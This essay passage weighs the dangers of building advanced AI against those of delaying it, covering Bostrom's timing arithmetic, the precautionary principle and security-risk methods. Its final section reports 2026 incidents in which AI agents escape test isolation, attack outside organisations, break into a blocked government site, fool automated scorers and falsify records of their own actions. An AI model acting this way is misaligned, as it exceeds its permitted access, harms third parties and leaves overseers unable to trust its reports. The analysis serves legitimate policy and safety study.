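Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he counts these ordinary deaths as part of the danger of waiting. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years. If launching it immediately has a chance x of killing everyone, the launch still lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%.

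This does not mean that developers should accept a 97% risk when they could wait and reduce it. Bostrom's rule for timing resembles Binder's, but he maximises expected years of life and allows some danger to remain after the launch. If the yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ afterwards, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in p exceeds m₀(1 − p) − m₁. In the earlier example, where p starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about three and a half months if m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The same safety work justified a delay of 30 years when the only danger in waiting was a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's argument for hurrying is therefore mainly about ageing and disease, and it does little to show that forgoing superintelligence is a security risk.

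Bostrom expects safety to improve quickly for weeks or months after an advanced AI system is built, and more slowly after that. This is because researchers can learn more once they have the actual system to test. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan assumes that developers can contain a dangerous system during the pause and that competitors will let them wait. The 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents make the first assumption harder to take for granted.

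People would disagree about when to launch advanced AI even if they agreed about its danger. Someone who is old or seriously ill may die during a ten-year delay, so they have more reason to want an early launch than a healthy young person. People who care less about distant benefits should usually accept a longer delay, unless they expect life after the launch to be much better as well as longer. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the call for speed altogether. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65.

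Future generations hardly count in this calculation, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it settles what to do. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he originally planned to also examine which timing would minimise existential risk, but set that aside. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" reached a very different conclusion, mostly because it counted everyone who might ever live. It argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If a successful civilisation would last a billion equally good years, a ten-year delay would lose ten of them, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain ten million on average.

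### Stagnation as a catastrophe

Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future, and some of them argue that never building advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition of that term includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

If misaligned AI kills everyone this century, humanity achieves none of its potential. But suppose people refuse to build advanced AI, live much as they do today for another 100,000 years, and then die out when a supervolcano erupts. If they could otherwise have settled other planets and lived far better lives, they might have achieved only a billionth of their potential. By that measure, stagnation is almost as bad as extinction and far worse than a future in which people achieve half their potential.

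This argument assumes that humanity could not protect itself or spread beyond Earth without advanced AI. Nobody knows whether that is true. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, so people can already make some progress against natural threats. The argument also assumes that people would keep refusing to build AI for 100,000 years, but a society could reverse that decision later, whereas extinction is permanent.

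This argument considers never building advanced AI, while most proposals are for delays. A society that waits 30 years and then builds AI safely loses only 30 years of an immense future. "Astronomical Waste" implies that a longtermist should welcome such a delay if it makes success even slightly more likely.

The argument does count against a delay that might become permanent. In the earlier example, with a background risk of 0.1%, a ten-year delay raised the chance of survival from 80% to 92%. If a permanent ban were as bad as extinction, the delay would still be worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below about 13%.

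Bostrom suggests that postponement could become endless because the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety work, and their successors may make the same choice when those decades are over. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that controls the timing. The danger is therefore greatest under a strict global treaty with no end date, like the one Scher and colleagues propose. It is small when one company or country pauses by using up part of its lead, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up.

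### Whether AI lowers the other risks

The case for hurrying also assumes that advanced AI would make other catastrophes less likely. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to advise governments on the consequences of their decisions, help them avoid war and counter new biological weapons. But it might remove only part of the background risk. If it halved a background risk of 0.1%, and the aim was to maximise humanity's expected years of survival, the best delay in the earlier example would rise from 30 years to 37. If it left the background risk unchanged, there would be no security reason to hurry.

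Less advanced AI systems could make the world more dangerous before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political instability and a higher risk of war between major powers. Medical benefits would come more slowly, so he expects any sharp change in death rates as such systems appear to be an increase.

He uses this as a reason to keep any pause at that stage short. If AI tools that people could already download raised the background risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, the best delay in the example would fall from 30 years to 19. But it is also a reason not to rush towards that stage, because a pause that began before the dangerous tools existed would help keep the background risk low. Pausing after they had spread would leave people living with them for longer.

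Narrower AI might provide some of the protection without the transition risk. Systems built for one task could design vaccines, detect outbreaks or track asteroids. If they halved a background risk of 1%, the best delay before superintelligence would rise from 8 years to 14. Specialised AI or ordinary medical research might also slow ageing. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would live to see it.

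Narrower systems have risks too, since a tool that designs vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. They are also more useful against some dangers than others. Protecting the Earth from asteroids mainly requires telescopes and enough warning. Nuclear war may be the hardest danger for any AI to reduce. Governments already know how to dismantle their weapons and keep them largely because they do not trust one another.

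## What precaution recommends when both choices carry risk

Calculating the best time to launch advanced AI requires probabilities that nobody can measure. The precautionary principle is supposed to let people decide without them. In its everyday form, "better safe than sorry", it seems to rule out building a machine that might kill people. But if a country that refuses to build the machine might fall under a rival's control, the principle seems to rule out refusing too.

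### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protective measures. A government could accept this and still build advanced AI at full speed if it judged that no way of slowing down was cost-effective.

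In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a stronger version at a conference in Wisconsin convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even if the damage would be minor or the precautions expensive. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and asks decision makers to consider not going ahead with it.

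In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviews many formulations of the precautionary principle. He borrows a list of four from Richard Stewart, which applies to AI fairly easily.

| Version | General rule | Applied to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty is no bar to regulation | Governments may act before anyone has proved that loss of control is likely |
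| Margin of safety | Keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Developers stop well short of capabilities that tests or forecasts link to danger |
| Best available technology | Use the best protection unless the activity carries no appreciable risk | Developers use the best known methods of security and control |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless its supporters show that it carries no appreciable risk | Nobody trains a more capable model until its developer has shown this |

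Only the prohibitory version of precaution comes close to ruling out advanced AI. Someone who rejects that version could still support other precautions, such as pacing development or stricter security.

### Every option forbidden

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle but objects to a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. He calls such a rule "literally paralyzing" because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so the rule forbids every course of action.

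AI illustrates the problem. Developing it might lead to loss of control, but forgoing it might leave a country vulnerable to a rival, and a pause might end in a sudden jump in capability. Each danger is plausible enough to trigger the strong precautionary rule.

Sunstein argues that people still find the precautionary principle helpful because they notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than equal gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be without considering how likely it is, and forget that regulation has side effects.

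These habits can bias people either for or against caution about AI. People don't notice the loss when a cure goes undiscovered, so restraint looks less harmful than it is. But wars and hostile governments come to mind much more easily than a superintelligence, which nobody has ever seen. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio fears that leaders will worry more about a rival's supremacy than about loss of control, because armed conflict is familiar and loss of control seems speculative.

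People who argue that not developing AI is a security risk are often making a precautionary argument themselves, since they want a government to act on an unproved danger from a rival. If they say that extinction is too speculative to justify a pause, they can't then treat the mere possibility that China will gain a decisive strategic advantage as reason enough to race.

### Learning from mistakes

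The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought caution often makes people less safe. In *Searching for Safety*, he argues that societies become safer by taking risks and learning from what goes wrong. While people wait for proof that something new is harmless, the hazards it might have reduced continue to harm them.

Wildavsky contrasts anticipation, which means predicting dangers and avoiding them, with resilience, the ability to recover from harm and do better next time. As Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* explains the idea, a free society lets many people make small experiments, and when some fail, everyone else learns from them. A regulator who demands "trial without error" prevents this. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024) used Wildavsky's argument against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, objecting that the bill relied on a government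 committee to choose the right safety measures.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits Wildavsky's account. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody died, and OpenAI changed how it trained and contained its models. If regulators had prevented every such mistake, developers might have kept trusting defences that didn't work.

But people can learn only from mistakes they survive. Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and extinction is the clearest case. His argument therefore supports using and testing systems whose failures would stay small, but not building one whose first failure people might not survive. Nobody knows which model will be the first with that risk. A developer who relies on trial and error has to stop before building it, which requires the kind of prediction Wildavsky distrusted.

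### Repairing the rule

Proponents of the strong version have two main answers to the objection that it causes paralysis. They can require precautions to pass the same test as the activities those precautions restrict, or they can apply the rule only to catastrophes.

The philosopher Daniel Steel takes the first route in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He describes a dilemma that critics pose, in which weak versions of the principle are true but trivial and strong ones contradict themselves. In reply, he first treats the principle as a template with three blanks, for the kind of harm, the evidence for it and the precaution. Two tests then limit how people may fill in the blanks. The consistency test rules out any precaution that the completed rule would also forbid. The efficiency test favors the cheaper of the precautions that remain.

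A rule against anything that might cause irreversible harm forbids developing AI, but it also forbids banning AI, because a ban might lead to lasting foreign domination. The ban therefore fails Steel's consistency test. A rule against anything with a plausible route to human extinction still forbids developing AI, but it may allow a ban. If every country stops, the ban probably creates no new route to extinction from AI, so it passes, leaving aside other catastrophes that AI might have prevented. If one country stops and a less careful rival takes the lead as a result, there is a plausible route to extinction, and the ban fails. On Steel's test, then, a joint halt is easier to justify than a halt by one country.

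The test also applies to the case for racing to superintelligence. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the precautionary principle could not justify if no version of it could consistently recommend a pre-emptive war. A race to superintelligence is a precaution against a rival, but it may also cause a catastrophe, so anyone who defends it on precautionary grounds has to find a version of the principle that does not also forbid it.

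Steel's tests work best when the harm from a precaution is clearly smaller than the harm it prevents. Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* reports Steel's example, in which climate change could severely hurt many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1 to 3.5% of the world's output by 2050. Manson complains that Steel never defines a catastrophe, which leaves no clear way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. With AI, both dangers could be enormous, and the result might depend on the definition. If foreign domination counts as a catastrophe, the rule can't recommend either choice, but if only extinction counts, domination is left out of the comparison, however likely it is.

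The other way to repair the rule is to apply it only where a catastrophe is possible. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends precautions against worst cases on three grounds. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters even when it is unlikely. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities, so an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits isn't possible.

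The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes a stricter version, which Steel summarises. It tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called maximin, but only if four conditions hold. AI meets some of them better than others:

- **Nobody knows the probabilities.** This is roughly true. Experts offer numbers, but they disagree widely and have no comparable cases to learn from.
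- **The precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe.** A joint halt that everyone honours might come close. A halt by one country does not.
- **The precaution costs very little.** Forgoing advanced AI would cost a great deal if it can do even part of what Amodei expects. A short delay costs much less.
- **Every alternative might end in catastrophe.** Critics of AI developers believe this about every way of going ahead. Amodei thinks careful development can make the risk very small, but he does not claim to have removed it.

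Steel argues that the decision is easy whenever all four conditions hold, so the rule offers little help with hard decisions. Whether to develop advanced AI is a hard decision. Gardiner's version supports a brief joint pause much more strongly than a permanent refusal by one country, but for reasons most people would have accepted without the rule.

If the rule covers only catastrophes, it also needs a way to exclude far-fetched ones, since a person can imagine a disaster following from anything. The philosopher Hopster notes that several writers therefore require a minimum of plausibility. It would be fair to hold both sides to the same minimum. People have seen dictatorships and conquests, and they have seen AI agents attack outside organisations without orders. They have not seen AI make a dictatorship or conquest permanent, or an AI agent escape human control for good.

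### The case for caution about AI

Bengio argues for precaution because nobody currently knows how to make a smarter-than-human system behave as its developers intend, or how to prove that it will. If such a system had goals of its own, it might resist attempts to switch it off, and people might be unable to stop it. Since the stakes are so high, he wants very strong evidence of safety before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. He thinks the reassuring arguments he has heard fall far short of that.

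Critics sometimes compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else, but Bengio replies that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. In a survey published in December 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of harm on the scale of human extinction at 5%. Bengio concedes that such figures are subjective and shouldn't settle policy alone, but a person wouldn't need to face an infinite loss to avoid a bridge with a 5% chance of collapsing. He also tells people who worry about delaying AI's benefits that doubling everyone's life expectancy soon would be worth little if the attempt killed them, so it may be better to find a cure for cancer slightly later.

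*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares a company deciding whether to release a powerful model to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. The company's choice differs in three ways: the possible benefit and harm are both far greater, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and the company doesn't ask the people it puts at risk. Häggström thinks each difference gives the company a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

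Häggström discusses how much risk to accept in terms of what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", the largest chance of extinction a person would tolerate for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson's is 2%, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own, but he puts it far below the present risk, which he judges to be well above 10%. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to have died out after 35 releases.

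That calculation assumes that each release carries the same risk. People have survived GPT-5, which was about to appear when Häggström wrote, and several stronger models since. The danger therefore probably comes less from the average release than from some future system that crosses a threshold. The warning still holds even though the arithmetic is weaker, because a developer who had released 34 harmless models could easily come to trust the 35th.

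Häggström gives little space to the objection about China. He says that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than Americans to destroy the world. That's surely true, but a single leader who thinks the danger is small is enough for a race. In his taxi analogy, the driver has no competitors, and if he waits, the passengers at worst arrive late. If a second driver were about to jump the same bridge with the same passengers on board, the first driver's refusal would be just as honourable but wouldn't protect them.

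### Who has to prove what

The Wingspread statement would require developers to show that their systems are safe before building them. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs treats this requirement as the real point of the strong principle, which makes companies study the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. He denies that the principle demands the removal of all risk or ignores trade-offs. It sets a default for when evidence is missing, much as a fail-safe rule in security engineering denies access until someone grants it.

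There are good reasons to place this burden on developers: they know most about their systems, they can pay for research, and they profit if the project succeeds, while everyone shares the loss if it fails. But as Sunstein points out, the effect of the burden depends on what they have to show. If they must show that a superintelligence can't possibly escape control, the burden amounts to a ban. Häggström asks for a convincing demonstration that the risk is small, which is more reasonable, but he doubts that existing tests can provide one. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A model that is able and willing to deceive its testers may also pass, so testers can trust the results only if they already know that the model won't deceive them.

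A government that bans AI also imposes a risk, including on citizens who would rather have had the technology's protection. Steel argues that regulating is itself an action. He therefore rejects the defence of precaution which holds that restraint is morally safer because causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Unlike a company that declines to build a dangerous system, a government that forbids everyone to build it is acting, and it owes its citizens some evidence that the ban will make them safer.

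Requiring consent doesn't settle whether to develop advanced AI or stop. Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto, as patients have over their own treatment, would stop every large project, so he asks instead for democratic approval by voters who understand the risks. But American voters can't consent for Chinese or Brazilian voters to the risks of development, or to the risks of stopping if that leaves other countries exposed to a less careful developer.

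### What waiting can buy

Delaying AI has a value beyond any safety work done in the meantime, because a country can usually reverse a delay but nobody can undo an extinction. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares this kind of precaution to buying a financial option. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to accept some losses now to keep the ability to prevent it later.

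Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system has a 5% chance of being uncontrollable. Launching it is worth 100 if it is controllable and −1,000 if it is not, so an immediate launch has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Suppose also that a year's delay reduces the benefit of a controllable system to 90 but produces a test that always identifies an uncontrollable one. If the developer waits and launches only if the system passes, the expected value rises to 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, so the option to wait is worth 40.5.

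The gain from waiting comes entirely from what the developer learns. If the year produced no useful test, waiting would lower the expected value from 45 to 35.5. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the test catches at least 19% of uncontrollable systems and never rejects a safe one. Häggström's doubts about testing therefore create a problem for supporters of a pause as well as for developers, because if no test can be trusted, a launch is hard to justify but a delay also provides less information.

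Gradual use keeps some of the same value. A developer can give a system to a few users with limited permissions, watch what goes wrong, and withdraw it if necessary. This works well against dangers that show up on a small scale, such as faulty medical advice. It gives much less protection against a system that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction, and it gives no protection once anyone can download the model.

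### Losses that may last

Waiting keeps options open only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) urges precautions against worst-case outcomes "before it is too late", but it also describes the fear that whoever builds artificial general intelligence first could gain a permanent advantage. Bengio favours slowing down but takes this fear seriously. He thinks advanced AI could help autocrats stay in power and might even bring about an autocratic world government, and he calls the competition with China a "tragic dilemma".

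Whether delay is prudent can depend on whether a rival is also building. In the launch example, suppose that waiting a year also gives a rival a 20% chance of taking a permanent lead. With a perfect test, waiting is still better unless the loss from that lead exceeds about 200, or twice the value of a successful launch. If the test catches only half of the uncontrollable systems, that threshold falls to about 78.

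A loss can be irreversible without being as final as extinction. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time doesn't run backwards. He distinguishes two more useful meanings, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. Extinction is irreversible in both senses. Losing the lead in AI would be an irreversible loss of flexibility only if the new leader could stop others from catching up. Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of American ones, which suggests that a better model alone wouldn't be enough to do that.

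A lasting autocracy is a much stronger example. Soviet rule ended after about seventy years, partly because officials and soldiers stopped defending it, but a government whose police and army were machines might not depend on anyone's loyalty. Even so, unlike the dead, people living under it would have some chance of recovering their freedom, perhaps after generations. Racing doesn't clearly avoid this danger if Katzke and Futerman are right about the threat to American democracy. Bengio also points out that if people lose control of a superintelligence, it won't matter which political system they preferred.

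### A worked comparison

Suppose that developing advanced AI carries a 5% chance of human extinction, while forgoing it carries a 20% chance of domination by a rival. These numbers are invented. If E is the harm of extinction and D is the harm of domination, the expected loss is 0.05E from developing and 0.20D from forgoing, so developing is worse if E is more than four times D.

Many people would consider extinction more than four times as bad as domination, particularly if they care about future generations or expect the domination to end. Someone who imagined permanent and brutal tyranny might not. The comparison can't settle this disagreement about how much worse extinction would be.

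Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, recommends forgoing advanced AI, because the worst result of developing it is extinction and the worst result of forgoing it is domination. It would recommend the same if the chance of extinction were one in a billion and domination were almost certain, which is a good reason not to rely on it when people have even rough estimates of those probabilities.

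The answer changes if the rival builds the system after the first country gives it up. If the rival's system also has a 5% chance of killing everyone, both choices can end in extinction, so maximin no longer favours either. Developing now has the lower expected loss, however bad extinction is, because forgoing the system leaves the risk of extinction unchanged and adds the risk of domination.

In the cases between these, the rival might or might not build the system, or might build it more safely. The table holds the chance of domination at 20% and shows how the recommendation changes as the chance of extinction after forgoing the system rises.

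| Chance of extinction if the country forgoes AI | Developing is worse if extinction is more than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 times as bad as domination |
| 1% | 5 times |
| 2.5% | 8 times |
| 4% | 20 times |
| 5% or more | Never |

Minimax regret, another cautious rule, breaks the tie that maximin leaves. It recommends the choice with the smallest possible regret, where regret is how much worse the outcome is than the best the chooser could have achieved. Steel warns that it can conflict with maximin, though it doesn't in this example. Suppose that extinction counts as a loss of 100 and domination as a loss of 20, and that the technology is either fatal or safe whoever builds it. If the rival will build it anyway, the first country's choice makes no difference when the technology is fatal, but abstaining may bring a regret of 20 when it is safe. Minimax regret therefore recommends developing it.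 If the rival would not build a fatal system, developing could bring a regret of 100, so the rule recommends forgoing the technology.

This assumes that the first country's system would replace the rival's. If the rival would build its system either way, and each system had an independent 5% chance of causing extinction, developing would raise the total extinction risk from 5% to 9.75%. Developing would then be worse if extinction were more than about 4.2 times as bad as domination, which is nearly the same threshold as when the rival built nothing.

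Precaution therefore supports abstaining only if abstaining lowers the total risk. A joint halt lowers it most, for as long as the halt lasts. Bengio writes that if countries could coordinate perfectly, they could apply the precautionary principle and avoid any experiment with more than a trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled system. A country acting alone can rule out only its own experiments, so it must first judge whether its restraint would stop a rival's experiments, leave them unchanged or make them more likely.

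## How security professionals weigh the two risks

Security professionals often have to judge how an opponent will react to a precaution. Those who plan national defence and those who protect computer systems share several habits of thought. These habits mostly favour developing advanced AI when the danger is a rival state, and restraint when the danger is the AI itself.

### Doing nothing has a score

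The US Department of Homeland Security has scored the risk of terrorism by multiplying three numbers: the threat (the chance that someone attacks), the vulnerability (the chance that an attack succeeds) and the consequence (the harm if it does). Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone attacks a port this year, an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would do $200 million in damage. The risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $10 million a year.

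A port manager who decides against a new fence still carries the risk the fence would have reduced, so an analyst scores doing nothing like any other choice. An analyst could score the risk of forgoing advanced AI in the same way, by asking who might attack a country without the technology, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do. That risk might still score lower than the risk of developing the technology.

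Security professionals also expect opponents to adapt. Unlike a flood, a burglar who can't open one window tries the next. Defences that never change become weaker as attackers learn about them. By the same reasoning, a country that stops improving its AI may become easier to attack even if nothing at home has changed.

Military planners try to judge a rival by its capabilities, because a government can change its intentions in a week but may need years to build a weapon. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering" after American executives called for a slowdown. A planner would give his words little weight and look at what Chinese models can do. In its 2001 defence review, the US Defense Department adopted a related method, capabilities-based planning, which focuses on how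 an enemy might fight because nobody could be sure who the next enemy would be.

Nobody strictly follows the rule of planning for a rival's capabilities rather than its intentions. Britain and France have enough nuclear missiles to destroy many American cities, but American planners don't prepare for an attack by either because they trust both governments. The rule can also exaggerate threats, as it did with the missile gap, since a rival rarely does everything it could. Capabilities are a good guide to what to prepare for, but planners also need to consider intentions to estimate how likely an attack is.

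Competent security professionals don't promise zero risk. They add protections until another isn't worth adding, and someone then accepts the remaining, or residual, risk. In US government agencies, a senior official must sign off on that risk before a computer system goes into operation. People used to this may find it unreasonable to demand proof that AI is safe, because no system they run could meet that standard. However, the official who signs off is responsible for the agency whose data is at stake, whereas much of the residual risk that an AI company's executives accept for a new model falls on people outside the company.

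### When the attacker moves

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the formula. One of his objections is that intelligent attackers look at the defences before they choose a target, so defenders can't treat the threat as a fixed number. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an attacker is at first equally likely to strike either of two sites.

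| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 |
| Site B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 | 8 |
| Site A after hardening | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Site B if the attacker always chooses it | 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 16 |

Hardening site A seems to cut the total risk from 18 to 10.5. But if the attacker notices and moves entirely to site B, the total is 16, a reduction of 2 instead of 7.5. An attacker who wanted to do the most damage would move to B as soon as A's vulnerability fell below 0.16. Money spent on A beyond that point would achieve nothing unless the defender also hardened B.

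Cox also objects that the three numbers depend on one another. Suppose a warehouse has a guard on half of all nights, the guard always stops burglars, and burglars come every unguarded night but never on a guarded one. The average threat and average vulnerability are both 0.5, so the formula gives a 25% chance of a successful burglary each night, when the real chance is 50%.

An analyst makes the same mistake with AI by scoring an American decision as if China's behaviour were fixed. Building a better model may make the United States less vulnerable, but it may also increase the threat by leading China to speed up. Strict rules at home may make American developers safer while the work moves to less careful ones, much as the attacker moves to site B. The error can therefore make either development or restraint look safer than it is. Cox recommends modelling the opponent's choices directly,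 as the models of an AI race are meant to do.

The formula can also mislead because analysts choose which threats to include. If they list only attacks by outsiders, the results can't show that a defensive system is the greater danger.

### The system as a possible insider

Computer security has its own rules for dangers inside an organisation. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out several in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and programmers still learn them. One is least privilege, which means that every user and program should have only the access its job requires. For example, an AI agent that summarises a hospital's appointments should not be able to change prescriptions.

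Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's rules, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless someone has granted it. They reasoned that people quickly notice a mistake that keeps them out, because they can't do their work. If a system instead allows everything except what someone has blocked, a mistake lets people in and may go unnoticed for a long time.

Many security teams also plan as if an intruder had already got in. They divide their networks so that one stolen password gives access to very little, and they watch for odd behaviour inside. PostQuantum's *Marin's Statement on AI Risks*, by a cyber risk specialist, applies the same caution to AI. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that attacked its own operator, though he and the Air Force later said this was only a thought experiment. The story worried Marin less than the official view that security architecture would contain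 any such system, because nobody can promise that it would.

An insider threat is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, deliberately or not. A capable AI agent fits this description well, since it has passwords and permissions and can act on its own. In an invented example, a power company puts the chance of an outside attack at 50% and is considering using an AI agent to help defend itself. The agent has a 10% chance of acting outside its instructions, and if it did, supervisors would fail to stop it half the time.

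| Choice | Risk from outsiders | Risk from the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent with access to everything | 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 15 | 25 |
| Agent with limited access | 0.5 × 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 | 15.5 |

If the company ignored the risk from the agent, it would give the agent access to everything, which is the worst of the three choices. Limiting the agent's access makes it slightly worse at defense but much less dangerous as an insider.

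Security habits such as least privilege restrain how people use AI more than whether they build it. Companies employ people knowing that a few will steal from them, and manage the danger with supervision and limited access. The same reasoning counts against building a system only when nobody could supervise it. A superintelligence might be such a system, and limiting its access would offer little protection if it could get around the limits.

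It is also unclear what a fail-safe default would be for a whole country. An electric lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape a fire, but it also lets burglars in. Similarly, halting AI development protects a country from losing control of AI but exposes it to a rival that continues, so a security engineer would need to know which danger was greater before calling a halt in development the safe default.

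### What AI agents did in 2026

Four incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can behave like insider threats even when nobody has asked them to do harm.

In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

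They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its inquiry was limited because the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted.

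The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during six of those runs. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

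The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, while a newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but accepts that three incidents can't establish a trend. It regards the episode as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reasonably explains how the models reached the internet, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued.

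Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alarm and has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

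The fourth incident, in June, happened while an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not during a hacking test. An Australian government website blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent broke into the site, which publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

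People responded slowly, according to documents that the government later gave to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office knew.

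### How the habits fared

The incidents support the habit of expecting an opponent to adapt, even when the opponent has no hostile purpose. When agents met an obstacle, they looked for another route, as attackers do when a defender strengthens one site. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the agent had refused to take no for an answer. Blocking one undesirable route may therefore only redirect a persistent agent to another.

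Anthropic's misconfiguration also illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about mistakes that leave access open. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither the company nor its testing partner noticed the open connection until July. The two victims that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either.

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access and accepted the risk. It considers that decision reasonable for earlier models but says it did not revisit it quickly enough as models improved. People who accept a residual risk usually assume the system will stay roughly the same, which is a poor assumption about AI. AISI will now require staff to justify internet access each time, and it wants tests designed on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. It argues that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. This applies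 the planner's rule about capabilities and intentions to an AI system instead of a rival state.

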